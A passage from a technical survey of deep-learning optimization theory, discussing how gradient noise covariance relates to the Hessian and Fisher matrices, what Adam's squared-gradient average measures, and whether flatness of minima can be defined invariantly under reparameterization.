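The weights also distort the shape of the matrix. An example with an error of 10 counts ten thousand times as much in $C$ as one with an error of 0.1, though the two count equally in $F$. So $C$ mostly describes the examples on which the model has large errors.

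$C$ is formally a generalized Gauss-Newton (GGN) matrix if the network's output is taken to be the probability $b$ of the correct label, but Kunstner and colleagues explain why this version approximates $H$ poorly. A GGN leaves out the part of $H$ that is weighted by the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. Here the loss is $-\log b$, and its slope $-1/b$ is never smaller than 1 in size, so the omitted part need not vanish even on a perfect fit. Kunstner and colleagues propose reserving the name "generalized Gauss-Newton" for cases where the slope can reach zero.

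### Why reaching a minimum is not enough

People often argue that $C$ approaches $F$ once the model fits the data well. Kunstner and colleagues stress that this requires realizability and enough data for the model's capacity, though readers often take "fits the data well" to mean only "near a minimum".

For neural networks, these conditions are hard to satisfy together. A small model probably can't reproduce the true distribution of labels. A very large one may be able to, but it can also fit almost every training label, which drives the individual gradients, and therefore $C$, towards zero.

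They illustrate the first condition with logistic regression on 1,000 points from two equally common Gaussian classes. Logistic regression is the correct model if both classes have the same covariance, because the log-odds are then a linear function of the inputs. In that case, $C$ and $F$ gave similar quadratic approximations to the loss around the minimum. They then broke the assumption, once by giving the classes variances of 3 and 1, and once by correlating the two input coordinates positively in one class and negatively in the other. Both times, $C$ approximated $F$ poorly, even at the minimum. Yet the classifier was right at least 85% of the time in these two cases, compared with 73% where the matrices agreed, so high accuracy is not evidence that a model is correctly specified.

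They repeated the exercise with linear regression, including one case that can be worked out by hand. The inputs $x$ come from a standard Gaussian, the labels are $x + \frac{1}{2}x^2$ plus noise of variance 1, and the model is a straight line. With unlimited data, the best line has slope 1 and intercept $\frac{1}{2}$. $H$ and $F$ are both the identity matrix, so the loss curves equally in the slope and the intercept. But the line's errors are largest at extreme values of $x$, where the slope matters most, and $C$ gives those points extra weight. Its diagonal entries are 3.5 for the slope and 1.5 for the intercept. Anyone reading $C$ as curvature would think the loss curves more than twice as much in the slope as in the intercept, and collecting more data would not correct the mistake.

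### Updates that point in opposite directions

Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by $F^{-1}$ before each step, which lengthens the step in directions where the predictions change slowly. Many optimizers use $C^{-1}$ instead. For one weight $\theta$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, the gradient is $\theta$, $F = 1$ and $C = \theta^2$. With a learning rate of 1, the natural gradient step is $-\theta$, which reaches the minimum. The step with $C$ is $-1/\theta$, which grows as the weight approaches the minimum, from a length of 0.1 at $\theta = 10$ to a length of 10 at $\theta = 0.1$.

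Kunstner and colleagues compared the two methods on linear models with full-batch gradients, using grid search to choose each method's step size and stabilizing constant. On a1a, a classification dataset, $C$ worked well. On a breast-cancer dataset, it gave good directions but badly scaled steps, which made training worse. On the Boston housing data, a regression problem with 506 examples, the two updates pointed in nearly opposite directions for part of the run.

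Both updates go downhill, but they can still be almost 180 degrees apart, because a positive definite matrix guarantees only that each step lies within 90 degrees of the steepest descent direction.

These are small problems chosen as counterexamples. They refute the general argument for $C$, but they don't show how much the matrices differ in a large network.

### How one bad prediction breaks the guarantee

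Written out in full, the bound that Thomas and colleagues proved on the distances between the matrices is

$$\|F - H\|^2 \le \beta_1 \chi^2, \qquad \|F - C\|^2 \le \beta_2 \chi^2, \qquad \|C - H\|^2 \le (\beta_1 + \beta_2)\chi^2$$

where $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the data and model distributions. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ limit how large the single-example Hessians and gradient products are on average, with labels drawn from the model.

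One confident mistake can greatly increase this bound while barely changing the loss. If each input has one fixed label and the model gives that label probability $p$, the example contributes $-\log p$ to the loss and $1/p - 1$ to the divergence, before averaging. Suppose a classifier fits 999 of 1,000 examples almost perfectly and gets the last one wrong. If its probability for the last example's label falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the average loss rises by less than 0.01, but the divergence rises from about 0.1 to about 1,000.

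The bad prediction makes the upper bound too large to guarantee that the matrices are close, but they may still be close. In the one-weight logistic model, for instance, a single example adds at most $1/N$ to $C$, however wrong the prediction.

In several dimensions, the mean-estimation example shows that gradient noise and curvature can differ in shape as well as in size. $H$ and $F$ are the identity, so the curvature is the same in every direction, while $C$ at the best fit is the covariance matrix of the data. If the data vary nine times as much in one direction as in another, so does the gradient noise.

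### The argument from units

Recording the same data in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every entry of $C$ by 10,000 but leaves $H$ as the identity. A constant of proportionality between $C$ and $H$ must therefore have the units of the loss, as Zhang and colleagues argue.

Thomas and colleagues give the example of linear regression with label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ at every input, where $C = \sigma^2 H$ at the true weights. The average loss there is $\sigma^2/2$, so the constant is twice the loss. The matrices are perfectly aligned, but they are equal only if $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance that the squared-error loss assumes.

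A defender of $C = H$ could fairly reply to the argument from units alone that the equality was only meant to hold on the natural scale of a log-likelihood, which nobody is free to multiply by ten. But the formula $(\eta/4B)\,\text{tr}(H)$ for the average loss still fails as a general law of SGD. If the loss is multiplied by ten and the learning rate is divided by ten, SGD takes exactly the same steps through weight space, so the average loss must be ten times as large. The formula predicts no change, because $\eta$ falls tenfold while $\text{tr}(H)$ rises tenfold. Replacing $\text{tr}(H)$ with $\text{tr}(S)$, which rises a hundredfold, gives the correct tenfold increase.

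### The average loss without the assumption

The correct formula takes only a few more lines than the original derivation. Keep the quadratic bowl and the stochastic differential equation, but let the noise covariance $S$ be any matrix. Let $V$ be the covariance of the weights around the minimum once training has settled. The pull of the bowl contracts $V$ at the rate $HV + VH$, and the noise expands it at the rate $(\eta/B)S$. At equilibrium the two balance:

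$$HV + VH = \frac{\eta}{B}\,S$$

Yazhen Wang proved a version of this equation in *Asymptotic Analysis via Stochastic Differential Equations of Gradient Descent Algorithms* (2017), for small learning rates and large batches. Taking the trace of both sides gives $2\,\text{tr}(HV) = (\eta/B)\,\text{tr}(S)$. The average loss above the bottom of the bowl is $\frac{1}{2}\text{tr}(HV)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[L] - L(\theta_*) = \frac{\eta}{4B}\,\text{tr}(S)$$

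The curvature has gone, and the derivation did not require $H$ and $S$ to have the same eigenvectors.

Suppose two one-dimensional valleys have curvatures 1 and 100, and both have gradient noise of variance 40. With learning rate $\eta = 0.1$ and batch size $B = 10$, the weight's variance is 0.2 in the flat valley and 0.002 in the sharp one. The average loss above the minimum is half the curvature times this variance, so it is 0.1 in both.

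The mean-estimation problem can test both formulas, because its equilibrium has an exact solution that doesn't rely on the continuous-time approximation. With data variances of 9 and 1 in two directions, and the same $\eta$ and $B$, the exact average excess loss is 0.026. The formula with $\text{tr}(S)$ gives 0.025, and the one with $\text{tr}(H)$ gives 0.005.

Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, compare the two derivations and note that the general formula reduces to the one with $\text{tr}(H)$ if $S = H$. They also trained a 56-layer image classifier with various learning rates and batch sizes, and found that runs with the same $\eta/B$ had closely matching accuracy curves. This result is consistent with both formulas, since $\eta$ and $B$ enter each only through that ratio, though Luo and Wang count it as confirmation of the general one. Their measured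 traces are better evidence, because $\text{tr}(H)$ and $\text{tr}(S)$ clearly differed in every configuration.

So this derivation links $\eta/B$ to the width of minima only because it assumes $C = H$. If two runs have the same average excess loss, the one with the larger $\eta/B$ must be at a minimum with less gradient noise. Whether that minimum is also flatter depends on how noise and curvature are related, which has to be measured. The correlations that Jastrzębski and colleagues found between $\eta/B$ and curvature still hold, but this formula no longer explains them.

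The general formula also has a weakness. Wang requires $H$ to be positive definite at the minimum, but Thomas and colleagues note that most of the Hessian's eigenvalues in deep networks are close to zero. In a direction with no curvature, nothing pulls the weights back, so any noise there makes them drift indefinitely and they never reach the equilibrium that both formulas describe.

### Where curvature comes back in

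Thomas and colleagues derived the average loss for steps of finite size, assuming that the noise and the Hessian have the same eigenvectors. Their result multiplies each direction's contribution to $(\eta/4B)\,\text{tr}(S)$ by $1/(1 - \eta\lambda/2)$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction. With $\eta = 0.1$, a curvature of 1 increases the contribution by about 5%, a curvature of 10 doubles it, and a curvature of 19 multiplies it by 20. Above 20, SGD is unstable. Large learning rates therefore penalize sharp directions whatever the relation between $C$ and $H$, because the steps are too long for the curvature in those directions.

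The relation between noise and curvature matters much more for second-order methods such as Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$. Thomas and colleagues computed how many updates it takes to bring the loss within 0.01 of the minimum on a 20-dimensional quadratic with curvatures from 1 to 400. They held the total noise fixed, varied only its distribution across directions, and tuned the step size in each case.

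| Noise covariance | Updates with SGD | Updates with Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $H$ | 2,090 | 29 |
| Equal in all directions | 1,941 | 315 |
| Proportional to $H^{-1}$ | 1,731 | 2,663 |

SGD hardly responds, as expected if its average loss depends on $\text{tr}(S)$. For Newton's method, the same derivation gives a loss proportional to $\text{tr}(H^{-1}S)$, which rises from the first row by a factor of about 11 in the second and 97 in the third. The number of updates rises by factors of 11 and 92. An analysis that assumes $S = H$ covers only the first row, where second-order methods look best.

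### If C is not curvature, why do methods that use it work?

Kunstner and colleagues grant that optimizers based on $C$ succeed in practice. They suggest that these methods may be adapting to noise. Suppose the full gradient for one weight is $g$ and the minibatch estimate of it has variance $v$. Multiplying the estimate by a factor $d$ gives an average squared error of $(1-d)^2g^2 + d^2v$, which is smallest at

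$$d = \frac{g^2}{g^2 + v}$$

A weight with $g = 1$ and $v = 9$ should take a tenth of the proposed step, and one with little noise should take nearly all of it. The denominator is the average squared minibatch gradient, which for batches of one example is the corresponding diagonal entry of $C$. $C$ is a better choice than $F$ for this purpose because $F$ does not use the actual labels, so it does not measure the actual noise. The paper presents this as a possible explanation that few people have studied, and acknowledges that the full-matrix version would need every example's gradient at every step.

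Adam is the most prominent case. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization" describes the average of squares as "an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix". But Adam squares minibatch gradients computed from the actual labels, so for weight $j$ the average is roughly $g_j^2 + S_{jj}/B$. This is not even the diagonal of $C$ unless $B = 1$. The square root takes Adam further from natural gradient descent, though it prevents the steps from growing as the gradient shrinks.

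Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, made the noise reading precise for the case where both averages forget old gradients at the same rate. Let $m$ be the running average of the gradient and $\sigma^2$ Adam's implicit estimate of the gradient's variance around it. Apart from the learning rate and a small constant for numerical stability, they prove that the size and direction of each update are

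$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + \sigma^2}} = \frac{\text{sign}(m)}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/m^2}}$$

The weight moves by almost a full unit if the gradient is steady, but by 0.32 if the gradient's standard deviation is three times its mean. The paper proves that the exact variance form exists only when the two forgetting rates are equal. Common default settings use different rates, but equal rates were at or near the best in most of the paper's language-model experiments.

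Those experiments suggest that noise adaptation explains only part of Adam's advantage. Signum uses the sign of $m$ and ignores the variance estimate $\sigma^2$. On language models with 160 million parameters, the perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 53.62 with SGD, 23.23 with Signum and 21.86 with Adam, so Signum closed 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam. The remaining gap still matters, since Adam matched Signum's result with three quarters of the training budget, and replacing $\sigma^2$ with a constant did not recover the difference. But Orvieto and Gower also cite later work by Kunstner and others in which Adam beats SGD with full-batch gradients, where there is no minibatch noise to adapt to.

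Minibatch noise is only part of what $\sigma^2$ measures. It tracks how far each new gradient falls from the running average, and the gradient also changes as the weights move, by roughly the curvature times the step. On a nine-dimensional quadratic problem, Orvieto and Gower observed that $\sigma^2$ varied across blocks of weights with the local curvature. Adam can pick up some information about curvature this way, even though its average of squared gradients does not estimate $F$ or $H$.

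Recent papers still disagree about what that average measures. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) treats it as an estimate of noise variance. In its analysis, noise dominates the gradient and is assumed to have variance proportional to curvature, so the average squared gradient is also proportional to curvature. *Obliviate* (2026), on removing the influence of selected data from recommender systems, instead assumes that curvature is proportional to the square root of the average. If two weights have curvatures of 1 and 100, the ratio of their average squared gradients is 1 to 100 under the first assumption and 1 to 10,000 under the second.

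## The case that flatness depends on how the weights are written down

Many settings of the weights can produce exactly the same network function, and $H$ can differ between them even when it is computed exactly rather than replaced by $F$ or $C$. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) argue that flatness therefore cannot explain generalization on its own, because a flat and a sharp version of one function make the same predictions on new data. One form of their argument rescales the layers of a ReLU network, and the other changes the variables that describe the weights.

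### Rescaling two layers

Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$. If we multiply the weights of one layer by $\alpha$ and divide those of the next layer by $\alpha$, the two changes cancel for every input, so the training and test losses stay the same.

The two-weight network from the first section shows what happens to the curvature. Call its weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, so that the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$. Every point $w_1 = a$, $w_2 = 1/a$ fits the target exactly, and the Hessian there is

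$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1/a^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{tr}(H) = a^2 + \frac{1}{a^2}$$

The trace is 2 at $a = 1$ and 100.01 at $a = 10$, though both give the same function. The loss does not change along the curve of equivalent solutions, so one eigenvalue is always zero and the largest eigenvalue equals the trace.

Measures that don't use $H$, such as the size of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's low-loss region, have similar problems. Here the region with loss below $\epsilon$ is a strip around the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$. Its width at a given $w_1$ is $2\sqrt{2\epsilon}/w_1$, which shrinks too slowly for the total area to be finite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the region's volume is infinite at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, as long as neither layer is zero, so all such minima are equally flat by this definition.

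Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by the highest loss near the solution. Within a distance of 0.1, the loss reaches 0.011 around the point $(1, 1)$ and 0.50 around $(10, 0.1)$, where a step of that length can reduce the second weight to zero. Instead of a fixed distance, they used a box that allows larger moves for larger weights. This narrows the gap, but their score still rises about ninefold between the two points, compared with fiftyfold for the trace.

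Counting the large eigenvalues instead of taking the largest doesn't solve the problem either. In a deeper network whose Hessian has rank $r$, rescaling can push at least $r - n_{\min}$ eigenvalues above any chosen threshold, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of weights in the smallest layer.

### Changing the variables

The other form of the argument applies to any model. Suppose a loss has two minima, at $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 3$, both with curvature 36. Rewriting the model in terms of $\psi = \theta^2$ multiplies the curvature at each minimum by $(d\theta/d\psi)^2 = 1/(4\theta^2)$, so the curvatures become 9 and 1. With $\psi = \sqrt{\theta}$ the factor is $4\theta$, and they become 144 and 432. The minimum at $\theta = 1$ is therefore nine times as sharp as the other under $\psi = \theta^2$ but a third as sharp under $\psi = \sqrt{\theta}$, though neither change affects the model's predictions.

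Practitioners routinely make such changes. Weight normalization, for example, writes a weight vector as $s\,v/\|v\|$ and trains the scale $s$ and the vector $v$. The length of $v$ does not affect the function, so one can freely change the curvature with respect to $v$ by rescaling $v$. The table lists what Dinh and colleagues showed for each definition of flatness.

| Definition of flatness | Rescaling ReLU layers | Weight normalization, as a function of $v$ |
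|---|---|---|
| Volume of the low-loss region | Infinite at every minimum | Infinite at every minimum |
| Largest eigenvalue or trace of $H$ | No upper limit | Nonzero eigenvalues have no upper limit and can approach zero |
| Highest loss within a fixed distance | High for some version of every minimum | High for one version, arbitrarily low for another |
| The same, within a random subspace | No counterexample found | Arbitrarily low for some version |

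These results refute the claim that flatness by itself implies good generalization, but not the correlations that Keskar and colleagues measured, because those came from networks with the same parameterization and similar training. An explanation of those correlations has to involve the parameterization or the training procedure.

### How H, F and C transform

Let $T$ be the matrix of derivatives of the old weights $\theta$ with respect to the new variables $\psi$. By the chain rule, each example's gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ becomes $T^\top\nabla\ell_i$. $F$ and $C$ are averages of outer products of gradients, so at any weights

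$$F_\psi = T^\top F\,T, \qquad C_\psi = T^\top C\,T$$

The Hessian gains an extra term:

$$H_\psi = T^\top H\,T + \sum_j g_j\, \nabla_\psi^2\theta_j$$

At a minimum the gradient $g$ is zero, so the extra term vanishes and $H$ follows the same rule as the other two. Rescaling the layers changes $H$ by a rule of the same form. In the two-weight network, the Hessian at $(a, 1/a)$ is $DH_1D$, where $H_1$ is the Hessian at $(1,1)$ and $D = \text{diag}(1/a, a)$.

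Replacing $H$ with $F$ does not remove the dependence on $a$. The two-weight network fits its target exactly, so $F = H$ and the trace of $F$ also rises from 2 to 100.01. $C$ is zero because the network makes no error. If the labels instead scatter around 1 with variance $\sigma^2$, then $C = \sigma^2 H$ at the same solutions, and its trace rises by the same factor.

A matrix can transform consistently even though its trace changes. If a step $\delta_\psi$ in the new variables makes the same change to the network as $\delta_\theta = T\delta_\psi$ in the old ones, then $\delta_\psi^\top H_\psi\,\delta_\psi = \delta_\theta^\top H\,\delta_\theta$, so the predicted rise in loss is the same in both sets of variables. But the trace and the largest eigenvalue describe steps of length 1, and the length of a step depends on the variables. They are guaranteed to stay the same only when $T$ preserves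 lengths, as a rotation does.

The rules also affect comparisons between matrices. If $C = H$ at a minimum in one set of variables, it holds in every other set, and the same is true if $C$ is proportional to $H$. So where $C$ and $H$ differ, no change of variables can make them equal. Alignment is less robust. Let $H$ be the identity and $C = \text{diag}(1, 9)$, which share their eigenvectors, and define new variables by $\theta_1 = \psi_1 + \psi_2$ and $\theta_2 = \psi_2$. Then

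$$H_\psi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_\psi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the eigenvectors no longer match. When researchers find alignment between noise and curvature, the finding is specific to the parameterization they used.

### Stating the metric

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) traces the inconsistency to an omitted metric. A metric is a positive definite matrix $G$ that gives a step $\delta$ the squared length $\delta^\top G\,\delta$. Most work implicitly sets $G$ to the identity and leaves it out of the formulas. When the variables change, standard software transforms $H$ but keeps the identity as the metric, so a step of length 1 in the new variables can have a different length in the old ones.

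If we write the metric down and transform it by the same rule, $G_\psi = T^\top G\,T$, then

$$G_\psi^{-1}H_\psi = T^{-1}\left(G^{-1}H\right)T$$

The matrices $G_\psi^{-1}H_\psi$ and $G^{-1}H$ have the same eigenvalues, trace and determinant. In the example with two minima and $\psi = \theta^2$, the metric becomes $1/4$ at the first minimum and $1/36$ at the second. Dividing the new curvatures, 9 and 1, by these values gives 36 for both, as in the original variables.

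This answers the objection about changing variables, but the problem with rescaling remains. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ are distinct and lie in the same space. If the metric is the identity, their traces are 2 and 100.01, and that difference remains in any other variables if everything is transformed correctly. Kristiadi and colleagues treat such symmetries as a separate problem and leave it for future work.

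Their answer also leaves the choice of metric open, since any positive definite $G$ gives a consistent result. Researchers often choose $F$ because standard software transforms it correctly without further effort. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the GGN and $C$ share this property, so it is not a reason to prefer $F$. The choice matters in the two-weight network:

| Metric $G$ | Trace of $G^{-1}H$ at $(1, 1)$ | Trace of $G^{-1}H$ at $(10, 0.1)$ |
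|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2 | 100.01 |
| $\text{diag}(1/w_1^2,\, 1/w_2^2)$, which measures relative changes | 2 | 2 |
| $F$ plus the identity | 0.67 | 0.99 |

$F$ alone is not a valid metric here because it has a zero eigenvalue and therefore no inverse. Kristiadi and colleagues note that the same happens in overparameterized networks generally, and that practitioners usually add a multiple of the identity, called damping. In the table, damping brings back some of the dependence on $a$. A pseudoinverse, which ignores the zero eigenvalues, avoids this. But with squared error and a perfect fit, $H = F$, so the trace is just the number of nonzero eigenvalues, regardless of their size. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) nevertheless proposes that the geometry defined by $F$ may be the most natural one for flatness-aware training.

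The choice of metric can also change an experimental conclusion. Kristiadi and colleagues report that Adam finds much sharper minima than SGD when sharpness is measured with the metric implied by each optimizer. Adam's metric comes from its running average of squared gradients, and SGD's is the identity. The result does not depend on the parameterization, but it requires accepting a different metric for each optimizer.

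Another approach is to treat all rescaled versions of a network as a single point and measure curvature in the space of such points. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) develops this idea, but its definition still takes a metric as given. For the two-weight network, the new space has one coordinate, the product $v = w_1w_2$. If the target is $y$, the curvature at the minimum is 1 when we measure distance in $v$ and $y^2$ when we use $\log v$.

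Invariance to rescaling does not guarantee that a sharpness measure is linked to generalization. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats this invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a useful measure. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) considers it desirable but not necessary, because rescaling is only one of many ways to change the weights without changing the function.

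### Whether training reaches the sharp versions

Jastrzębski and colleagues accept that networks at some sharp minima predict well, but say that SGD "does not target them". If so, the examples constructed by rescaling may have little relevance to trained networks. Their formula for the width of minima assumes $C = H$, but one can defend part of their reply without that assumption.

For $\eta = 0.1$, the stability limit on curvature is about $2/\eta = 20$, which rules out the point $(10, 0.1)$. The limit still allows every $a$ between 0.22 and 4.47, and the trace varies tenfold over that range.

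Where training ends within that range depends on the starting point and the noise. Let $r$ be the average output error on a minibatch. One SGD step on the two-weight network changes $w_1$ by $-\eta r w_2$ and $w_2$ by $-\eta r w_1$. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

$$w_1^2 - w_2^2 \;\longrightarrow\; (1 - \eta^2r^2)\,(w_1^2 - w_2^2)$$

As the learning rate goes to zero, the difference $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays constant throughout training, so a run that starts at $(9.9995, 0)$ ends at $(10, 0.1)$. Training can therefore reach a very sharp minimum if the layers start unbalanced and the learning rate is small enough.

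Minibatch noise reduces the imbalance because it keeps $r$ from settling at zero. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) proves this for SGD in continuous time. If the labels have variance 1, the learning rate is $\eta = 0.1$ and the batch size is $B = 10$, then $r^2$ averages at least 0.1 and the imbalance halves in roughly 700 steps or fewer. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $B = 100$, halving can take about 700,000 steps. If the network fits every label exactly, $r$ is zero and the imbalance stops shrinking. Adding isotropic noise to the full gradient instead makes the imbalance grow without limit.

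The balanced solution is also the flattest in the two-weight network, but not in general. Ziyin and colleagues show that, for a pair of layers that allow rescaling, the drift stops where the layers have equal shares of the total gradient noise, $\text{tr}(S)$. Rescaling divides one layer's share of $\text{tr}(H)$ by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the other's by $\alpha^2$, so the flattest version is the one where these shares are equal. Suppose that at the flattest version each layer contributes 1 to $\text{tr}(H)$, but their noise shares are 16 and 1. SGD then drifts to $\alpha = 2$, where both noise shares are 4 and $\text{tr}(H)$ has risen from 2 to $\frac{1}{4} + 4 = 4.25$.

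Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that SGD on two-layer linear networks reached flatter solutions for some data distributions and sharper ones for others. Whether noise leads to the flat version therefore depends on how noise and curvature are related, which the assumption $C = H$ was meant to settle.

Stronger support for the reply comes from a result that involves no noise. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, study networks with $L$ linear layers and one output. The largest eigenvalue of $H$ at a minimum has no upper limit, but it does have a lower one. With half the squared error as the loss, the smallest possible value satisfies

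$$\lambda_{\min} \geq L\, q\, \|w^*\|^{2 - 2/L}$$

where $w^*$ is the best linear predictor (the one of smallest norm, if there are several) and $q$ is the mean squared input along its direction. For a chain of $L$ single weights with input and target both 1, the bound is $L$, and setting every weight to 1 achieves it. At $L = 2$ this is the value 2 found above. With ten layers, no exact solution is stable for a learning rate above 0.2. In their experiments, training failed at about the learning rate that the theory predicts.

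Marion and Chizat also prove that gradient descent with a vanishing learning rate and small initial weights ends where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is at most four times this lower limit, multiplied by the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the input covariance matrix. The layers start small and therefore nearly balanced, and they stay so for the same reason that $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays constant in the two-weight network. The result makes it plausible that ordinary training avoids the most extreme rescalings, although the proof covers only linear networks.

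Avoiding sharp minima does not by itself improve predictions. The proof assumes enough data to determine a unique best linear predictor, so every minimum computes the same function. Training is biased toward flat minima, but sharp ones would have the same test loss. Connecting flatness with generalization requires comparing minima that compute different functions.

In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) find the smallest $\text{tr}(H)$ that rescaling can achieve for each solution of a two-layer network that fits its training data exactly. The inputs are Gaussian, the number of examples $n$ equals the input dimension, and the labels depend on only a few directions of the input. One class of solutions predicts badly because the first-layer weights point away from those directions. With ReLU units, even the flattest rescaling of such a solution has a trace at least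 about $\sqrt{n}$ times the smallest possible for any exact fit. For 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

Vardhan and colleagues also show that when labels are built from a sum of functions that each depend on a single direction, every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalizes well, provided that label noise and approximation error are low. So rescaling does not erase every connection between flatness and generalization. But the guarantee applies only to solutions near the minimum trace, and it uses the trace computed in the usual weights with the identity as the metric.

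## The case that flatness can be measured properly

A flatness measure can avoid the problem that Dinh and colleagues raised if it gives the same score to every set of weights that computes the same function. The simplest fix is to multiply each layer's curvature by the squared size of its weights. Scaling a layer's weights by $\alpha$ divides its curvature by $\alpha^2$, so the product stays the same.

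### Multiplying curvature by the size of the weights

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, define relative flatness for layer $l$ as

$$\kappa_l = \|w_l\|^2\,\text{tr}(H_l)$$

where $w_l$ contains the layer's weights and $H_l$ is the block of $H$ for those weights. A low score means a flat minimum. In the two-weight network, the score of each layer is $a^2 \times 1/a^2 = 1$ for every $a$. When Petzka and colleagues rescaled the layers of trained image classifiers by random factors between 5 and 25, their scores did not change, while the plain trace lost most of its correlation with generalization.

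The score can still change if we rescale one neuron instead of a whole layer. Take a network with output $u_1v_1 + u_2v_2$, target 2 and all four weights equal to 1. The first layer's score is $(1+1)(1+1) = 4$. If we multiply $u_1$ by 10 and divide $v_1$ by 10, the function stays the same but the score becomes $101 \times 1.01 \approx 102$. Petzka and colleagues therefore also define a version for single neurons, $w_j^\top H_j w_j$, where $w_j$ contains the weights into neuron $j$. Neither kind of rescaling changes this version.

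Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, extend relative flatness to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. They use only the last layer, which has one filter $k_t$ for each class $t$. For an input with position-averaged features $\phi$ and predicted probabilities $\pi_t$, their score is essentially

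$$\|\phi\|^2 \sum_t \|k_t\|^2\,\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$$

averaged over inputs. The class outputs are linear in these weights, so the residual part of the Hessian is zero and $H$ equals $F$ for this layer. The formula is therefore exact, and on small test layers it took under a millisecond, compared with about three seconds for an estimate from 500 random probes. But the labels do not appear in it, so the score tends to fall as the network becomes more confident, whether or not its predictions are right.

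Rescaling a single neuron can change Taleghani and colleagues' score, as the previous example shows, although they say it does not. Multiplying one feature by 10 and dividing the matching filter weights by 10 can raise $\|\phi\|^2\|k_t\|^2$ from 4 to 102. Their formula also omits the terms in their starting definition that pair different classes. Without these terms, adding the same vector to every class filter changes the score, even though the softmax output stays the same.

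Adaptive sharpness compares each weight's movement with the weight's own size. As Kim, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fisher SAM*, describe it, the measure looks for the highest loss that such relative movements can reach:

$$\max_{\|\epsilon/|\theta|\,\| \leq \gamma} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

The division is separate for each weight. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the highest loss in the two-weight network is 0.011 for every $a$, but with an ordinary distance it depended strongly on $a$. Kim and colleagues object that a weight close to zero can hardly move, so the measure may miss sharp directions there.

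The Fisher–Rao norm, $\theta^\top F\,\theta$, replaces curvature with $F$. On the two-weight network it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & 1/a \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1/a^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ 1/a \end{pmatrix} = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4$$

for every $a$. The 4 has little to do with flatness, however. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms by $c$ multiplies its output $f$ by $c^L$, so $\theta^\top\nabla f = Lf$. With squared error, the norm is then $L^2$ times the average squared output. Every network that fits the training labels exactly has the same outputs on the training set, and therefore the same norm.

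The Fisher–Rao norm also depends on where we put the origin. If two minima at $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 3$ both have $F = 36$, their norms are 36 and 324. If we shift the parameter to $\psi = \theta - 2$, both norms are 36.

### The extra symmetries of attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have many more equivalent settings of the weights than rescaling produces. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token and uses only the inner products between them. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce the queries and keys, then for any invertible matrix $A$ we can replace them with

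$$W_Q A \quad\text{and}\quad W_K A^{-\top}$$

without changing the function. For a head with 64 coordinates, $A$ has 4,096 free entries, whereas rescaling the coordinates separately uses only 64 of them.

Adaptive sharpness changes under this mixing of coordinates. Suppose we train a single inner product $q \cdot k$ to equal 1 with squared error. The vectors $q = k = (1, 0)$ fit exactly, and so do $q = (10, 9)$ and $k = (1, -1)$. For small $\gamma$, the rise in loss that adaptive sharpness measures is proportional to $\sum_i w_i^2 H_{ii}$. This sum is 2 for the first pair and 362 for the second, even though the two pairs are equivalent under some $A$.

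Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that such symmetries explain why earlier studies found only a weak correlation between flatness and generalization in transformers. Like Miyagawa, they treat all equivalent settings as one point. They look for the highest loss within a ball around that point, measuring distance along the shortest paths in the space of these points. A first-order approximation of the paths gives adaptive sharpness, but they report that higher-order terms are needed to recover the correlation.

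Merging equivalent settings also removes directions in which $F$ is zero. Wang and Wang (2026) point out in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* that, for attention, $F$ cannot measure movement along a symmetry because the predictions do not change. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) develops a related approach, measuring the distance between merged points by how much the network's function changes. With squared error, $F$ defines the most direct distance of this kind.

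### Measuring steps by the change in predictions

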